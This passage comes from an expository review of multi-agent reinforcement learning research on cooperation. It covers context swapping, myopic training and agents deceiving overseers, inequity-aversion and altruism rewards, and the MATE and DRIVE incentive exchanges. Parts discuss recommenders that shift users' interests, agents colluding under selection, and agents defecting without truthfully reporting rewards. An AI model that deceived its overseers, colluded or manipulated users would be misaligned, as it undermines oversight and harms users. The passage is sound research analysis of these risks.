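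With context swapping, none of the Q-learners cooperated most of the time, and cooperation under population-based training fell almost to its level without selection. The main exception was a population of ten with one-step intervals, where agents still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time.

The remedy did not work in a simulated news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. In this model, showing an article increases users' interest in its topic, and users who dislike what they see visit less often. Over 20 trials, population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but it also changed users' interests more and the mix of users faster. This extra change appeared only once accuracy exceeded 60 per cent. At lower accuracy, population-based training caused less change than ordinary training, so a test on weak recommenders would not have revealed the problem.

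Context swapping made ordinary recommenders learn less well and did not significantly affect the changes under population-based training. Krueger and colleagues think it is unsuitable here because the copies drift apart, so a good recommendation in one may be bad in another. Real groups of users also differ, so the same problem would probably arise outside the simulation.

### Can training make an agent short-sighted?

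The forum post *Open Problems with Myopia* considers what a myopic agent, one with γ = 0, would do if it could reason about its situation. The post expresses the hope that such an agent would have no motive to deceive its overseers, because deception usually means giving up something now for a later gain. In the post's terms, myopic training, in which only immediate reward counts, does not guarantee myopic cognition, in which the agent itself cares only about the present.

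In their main example, pressing a button brings 1 point in this episode and costs 10 points in the next. Pressing is better at any γ below 0.1, and the authors want agents that reliably press. They describe several ways in which an agent with γ = 0 might still refrain:

- It may reason that its predecessor thinks as it does. If it refrains, its predecessor probably refrained too, which saves it 10 points at a cost of 1.
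- It may not know which step it is in. Suppose that pressing costs 10 points to every agent after step 1,000. An agent that thinks it has more than a 10 per cent chance of being one of them does better by refraining.
- It may have a different goal. An agent whose only aim is never to press the button refrains however little it cares about the future.

One proposal is to design agents with a deliberately limited decision theory, so that they would defect even against copies of themselves and never doubt who they are. A commenter replied that ensuring this would probably be about as hard as giving the agents the right goals.

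The commenters also disagreed about whether rewards can train myopia. One thought this would be extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, without a better understanding of which solutions training favours, and preferred to shape the agent's internal mechanism. Another argued that policy-gradient training already teaches reward-seeking agents to defect in prisoner's dilemmas, while selection between whole policies might lead them to collude. This commenter expected current methods to prevent collusion as long as training included sufficiently similar situations with several agents.

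Both cited Krueger and colleagues, whose results fit the second view better. REINFORCE passed the test, and population-based training often failed it. The Q-learner also failed, which isn't evidence against a claim about policy gradients but shows that avoiding selection between policies is not always enough.

These results reveal little about the reasoning that the post describes, however. Each REINFORCE policy was a single number, the agent's tendency to defect, and such an agent cannot think about its predecessor. A more capable agent that refrained from pressing would lose a point in each training episode, so a policy-gradient update should discourage refraining. This applies only to situations that occur during training, which is why the second commenter's proviso matters. More patience would again make things worse, because any γ above 0.1 gives the agent an ordinary reason to refrain.

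### Guilt and envy as rewards

Designers who do want cooperation can change the reward instead of γ. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, used a model of fairness from behavioural economics. An agent's reward is its own payoff minus two penalties:

- envy: a weight multiplied by how far the other agents are ahead of it, on average
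- guilt: another weight multiplied by how far it is ahead of the others, on average

In the students' game, a player who defects against a cooperator gets 50 and the cooperator gets 12. At R = 40, guilt makes cooperating the better reply to a cooperator if 50 − 38 × (guilt weight) is below 40, so the weight must exceed 0.26. At R = 32, it must exceed 0.47. Both results hold at γ = 0, so guilt can replace patience. But a player who faces a defector is never ahead, so they feel no guilt and still do better by defecting. Guilt therefore turns the game into a stag hunt in which mutual defection remains an equilibrium at every γ.

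Hughes and colleagues tested groups of five agents in the river-cleaning game Cleanup and in Harvest, where apples never grow back in an area picked bare. An agent could give up 1 point to fine another agent 50.

Rewards arrive at different times in these games, so the agents compared running totals in which older rewards gradually fade. An agent that is ahead is penalised at every step until its lead has faded, so even a small weight can matter. The best results came with weights of 5 for envy and 0.05 for guilt. If the total faded by 5 per cent a step, the guilt from one extra apple would subtract about 1 point overall, as much as the apple was worth. The fading rate depends on γ, so raising γ strengthens guilt and envy as well as making the agent more patient.

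Guilt worked best in Cleanup. In groups of five guilty agents, two regularly cleaned large amounts of waste, while ordinary selfish learners failed to cooperate. Envy did not help, since fining someone for eating apples does not make cleaning more attractive.

In Harvest, envy worked much better than guilt. A single envious agent among five was enough to make the group harvest sustainably, because it fined those who took too much. The apples lasted, but the group lost a large part of its rewards to fines.

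In experiments, delaying the guilt penalty in Cleanup or the envy penalty in Harvest removed its benefit. This suggests that the penalties help by giving agents an early signal of harm that would otherwise show up much later. A higher γ would give a delayed penalty more weight, but the agent would still have to learn which of its many earlier actions had caused it.

Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that guilty agents are easy to exploit. A selfish agent in Cleanup can eat the apples while the guilty ones clean, so the added reward works only if most of the group has it. If nobody retaliates, a more patient selfish agent still has no reason to help unless its own cleaning would bring it enough apples later.

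### Altruism combined with fairness

Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, gave agents a direct interest in each other's success. With two agents and positive returns, each maximises

(w × own returnᵖ + (1 − w) × other's returnᵖ)^(1/p).

The weight w measures selfishness, and p controls concern for equality. At p = 1 the formula is a plain weighted average, and lower values of p penalise unequal returns. (The paper describes p = 0 as indifference to inequality, but in its own formula p = 1 gives indifference.) The returns are discounted future totals, so a more patient agent, with a higher γ, gives more weight to everyone's later apples.

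Wei and colleagues compared this reward with three alternatives in a harder version of Cleanup, where the cleaning beam fails half the time. They trained ten pairs with each reward and counted an agent as a cleaner if it used the beam at least 50 times in a 1,000-step episode. They also trained pairs in Harvest.

| Reward | Cleanup: pairs in which both clean | Cleanup: joint reward per step | Harvest: joint reward per step |
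|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism and fairness | 9 of 10 | 0.31 | 0.72 |
| Average of both agents' rewards | 0 of 10 | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| Own reward | 0 of 10 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| Guilt and envy | 2 of 10 | 0.14 | 0.43 |

In the standard version of Cleanup, both agents cleaned in 6 of 10 pairs with the combined reward and 3 of 10 with guilt and envy. The Harvest figures come from training with a single random seed, so they are much less certain. They also show less benefit from guilt and envy than Hughes and colleagues found, but their groups were larger.

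The combined reward can be higher when a selfish partner takes most of the gains than when the two agents split them equally. Wei and colleagues set w = 0.3, which gives the other agent's return more weight than the agent's own. With their p of 0.2 for Cleanup, an equal split of 10 points gives the agent a combined reward of 5.0, while getting 2 points when the other gets 8 gives it about 5.5.

The experiments included no such partner, because both agents always had the same kind of reward. Wei and colleagues note that their agents tended not to punish free riders, so these agents would probably do as badly against defectors as the prosocial agents in Melting Pot did. More patience would not protect agents like these, because their own reward gives them little reason to resist.

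### Incentives that depend on the size of the payoffs

Agents can also reward and penalise each other directly. In one such method, MATE, they exchange tokens worth a fixed number of points, x. In the prisoner's dilemma, this adds 2x to each player's payoff for mutual cooperation. If only one player defects, x points pass from the defector to the cooperator.

Altmann and colleagues examined how changing the size of the payoffs affects such incentives. In their game, each agent gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3. The table shows an agent's payoffs in a single round, including tokens with x = 1.

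| Original payoffs multiplied by | Co-player cooperates: cooperate / defect | Co-player defects: cooperate / defect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 / −1 | −2 / −2 |
| 2 | 0 / −1 | −5 / −4 |
| 4 | −2 / −1 | −11 / −8 |

With the original payoffs, cooperating is never worse than defecting. With doubled payoffs, cooperating is better only if the co-player cooperates. With payoffs four times as large, defecting is better whatever the co-player does, because the token is too small relative to the payoffs to change which action is better.

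Without tokens, the grim trigger threshold is 0.5 whatever the size of the payoffs, so the agents were already patient enough for cooperation to be an equilibrium. A higher γ would not make the tokens large enough to change the single-round choice.

Altmann and colleagues proposed DRIVE, in which the incentive grows and shrinks with the payoffs:

1. An agent that does at least as well as it expected tells its neighbours the reward it has just received.
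2. Each neighbour subtracts this reward from its own recent average and sends back the difference.
3. The first agent adds the difference to its reward, and the neighbour subtracts it from its own. If there are several neighbours, the lowest difference counts.

Suppose one player keeps defecting against a cooperator. The defector reports 0, the cooperator has averaged −3, and the difference is −3. After the exchange, the defector has −3 and the cooperator has 0, so they have swapped payoffs. Cooperating is now better whatever the co-player does, even at γ = 0, and multiplying all payoffs by the same positive factor doesn't change this.

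The full swap requires repeated defection. After a long run of mutual cooperation, the cooperator's average is −1, so an occasional defection leaves the defector with −1, exactly what it would have got by cooperating.

The experiments compared DRIVE, MATE and other methods in the prisoner's dilemma, in the Coin Game with two and four agents, and in a version of Harvest with twelve. Each method ran 20 times over 4,000 epochs of ten episodes. With constant payoffs, agents trained with DRIVE and MATE cooperated most in the larger games. In further tests, the payoffs changed during training in four ways, including a steady rise to five times their original size and a decay to about 2 per cent of it.

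DRIVE maintained cooperation under three of the four schedules. Under the fourth, payoffs fluctuated and at times came close to zero, which briefly removed the dilemma. Cooperation dipped but soon recovered. MATE maintained cooperation only in Harvest under the steady rise. Elsewhere its cooperation fell, sometimes below that of learners without any incentives. Agents that learned how much to reward each other maintained cooperation in the four-player Coin Game but not in the other games.

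The token's size explains why MATE failed when payoffs grew, but not why it also failed when they shrank, since a token of 1 point should then have been more than enough. Perhaps with smaller payoffs the agents learned almost entirely from the tokens. The changes did not affect the ordinary learners because the researchers rescaled all returns to a standard size in each epoch. Hao and colleagues' agents, which had no such rescaling, often stopped cooperating when their rewards grew.

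DRIVE would also handle the drop from R = 40 to R = 32, which the agent with γ = 0.5 could not. After a full swap, an agent facing a cooperator earns R by cooperating and 12 by defecting. Against a defector, it earns 50 by cooperating and 25 by defecting, so cooperation is better whether R is 40 or 32. Rival sellers could likewise use the exchange to keep prices high, however impatient they were.

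The exchange works only if agents report truthfully. In Altmann and colleagues' analysis, a defector that does not report its reward keeps its 0 points while its victim keeps −3. They argue that such an agent gains no stable advantage because it gives up the benefits of the exchange. Those benefits are unclear in the two-player game, since the exchange between two cooperators is always zero. A selfish agent that could choose whether to report would do better in a single round by defecting without reporting. More patience could help, because if the co-player responds by defecting permanently, defecting without reporting is unprofitable at any γ above 0.5. But the agents would then have to learn to retaliate, which DRIVE was supposed to make unnecessary.
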